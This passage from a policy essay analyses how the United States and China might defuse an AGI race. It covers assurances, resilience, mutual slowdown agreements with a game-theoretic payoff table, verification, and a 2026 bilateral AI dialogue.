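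The inequality suggests that A can make B less likely to attack by reducing what B expects to lose, making sabotage less likely to work, making an attempt worse for B, or offering B more in the meantime. Most proposals combine these measures, some of which work against each other.

Assurances are meant to persuade B that A will not exploit its lead. RAND's *How to Stabilize the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025) recommends that the United States reject absolute versions of victory in its official language and accept the legitimacy of the Chinese Communist Party. It also proposes agreements to limit competition in cyberspace. Such statements could help if China's fears come mainly from what it thinks American leaders want. They do little to limit what a later American government could do with a decisive lead, which is the problem Fearon described.

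Delaney suggests that the United States could bind itself by building a rule into its AI systems that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to create a system without the rule. This is one of the few proposals that deals directly with the commitment problem, because the restriction would still apply after the balance of power had shifted. But China would have to be able to verify that the rule was there and that nobody could remove it. The United States would also have to trust an AI system to refuse the US government's orders, and Delaney doubts that it would restrict itself that much.

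Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments pay more attention to actions than to words. A rival may feel reassured if A remains vulnerable to severe enough punishment for its future behaviour. He also suggests that a multinational project could seem less threatening to China, even if China was not a member, because American allies might restrain the United States.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that there is too little trust for such promises to solve the problem, and sees them as a basis for further steps. But if B expects to fall behind, the promise would require it to give up its main source of leverage while A's lead kept growing, and B would have strong reason to break the promise if that lead became dangerous.

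He therefore puts most weight on resilience, and calls his strategy Resilient Equilibrium. Countries would hide, disperse and defend their AI infrastructure while preparing their societies for AI-enabled terrorism, cyberattacks and accidents. Burdette and Demelash also recommend dispersed and well-protected data centres, so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. Frelinger and Mueller give similar advice in their "Rideout" strategy, which draws on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

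In the model, the effect of resilience depends on who builds it. If B protects itself against the weapons that A might develop, it expects to lose less and has less reason to attack. If A protects its data centres, sabotage is less likely to work, so B is less likely to attack once the defences are finished. While A is still building them, however, B faces a second closing window for sabotage. Protecting societies therefore looks safer than protecting the leading project, although it takes longer and covers risks that nobody can fully predict. Mueller also notes that defences mostly have to cover many weak points at once, since an attacker can choose any that the defender has missed.

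### Agreements on the pace

An agreement to slow down would reduce the shift in power. If A delayed automating its research until B was ready to do the same, or if both limited how fast their systems could improve, neither would face a sudden loss of power. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to sabotage American projects would probably also accept limits on its own projects in exchange for limits on American ones. The United States would find a mutual slowdown easier to accept than a demand that it stop alone.

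*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses game theory to work out when two countries would keep such an agreement. In the model, each country chooses either a baseline strategy or an accelerated one that neglects safety, without knowing the other's choice, and exactly one of them develops AGI first.

For example, suppose the country that finishes first gains 10 and the other gains 4. Their chances of finishing first are equal if they choose the same strategy, but a country that accelerates alone has a 75 percent chance. If the winner accelerated, both countries also suffer a loss from the risks it took. The table shows one country's expected net gain when this shared loss is 1 and when it is 3.

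| | Other country holds back | Other country accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Shared loss of 1: hold back | 7 | 4.75 |
| Shared loss of 1: accelerate | 7.75 | 6 |
| Shared loss of 3: hold back | 7 | 3.25 |
| Shared loss of 3: accelerate | 6.25 | 4 |

With a shared loss of 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 6 instead of 7. With a loss of 3, a country that is confident of the other's restraint does best by holding back too. If each expects the other to accelerate, both accelerate and end up with 4. Talks and inspections can make a difference at this larger loss, because neither country wants to cheat on an agreement that it believes the other is keeping.

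Abraham and colleagues reach the same general conclusion, that countries race when they think the advantage of being first outweighs the risks. When they think the risks are greater, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. Similarly, in the later versions of Root's model, adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes competition worse, while adding risks that both countries share, such as misuse or loss of control, could make cooperation possible. These models suggest that an agreement on pace depends on both governments fearing the technology itself more than they fear coming second.

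Sarah Kreps, in the collection that includes Fearon's chapter, questions whether slowing down would help. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states are uncertain about each other's progress and may miscalculate. A faster and more open race might therefore be more stable. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed is itself dangerous, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. The commitment problem supports Brundage's view of speed, because a short race, though it leaves less time for mistakes, also leaves fewer chances to bargain before the balance shifts. Kreps's argument for openness holds whichever of them is right about speed.

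Verification is the hardest part. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms-control "dead zone" because its military and civilian uses are so similar and closely connected that inspectors would have to see a country's most sensitive secrets to tell them apart. They suggest a cartel of leading states and companies that would agree on standards, such as distinct hardware or watermarks, to make military systems recognisable. Such standards might calm fears about particular weapons, but they would not show whether a company had automated its research, since that work looks civilian until its results appear.

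The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American defence think tank, is sceptical of any such agreement. It argues that China has a history of accepting the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations, and that AI rules would disadvantage the United States more. Trade agreements are an imperfect comparison, because a country can gain by breaking one without endangering itself. If the main danger were a loss of control, cheating would harm China too, as in the example with the larger shared loss. The objection is stronger if Chinese leaders think the technology is safe and care mostly about who is ahead.

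In a 2025 paper, RAND researchers argued that at least some cooperation would probably leave both the United States and China better off, but that it would take deliberate diplomacy. The two governments made a start in September 2026. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The governments planned to hold the next exchange by November.

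A channel for incidents could help a government that has to decide quickly whether a failure in a data centre was an accident, an escaped AI agent or the first step of an attack. It would not stop A's lead from growing. The dialogue could address the commitment problem only if the two governments used it to discuss how fast each may automate its research and what each would let the other inspect.
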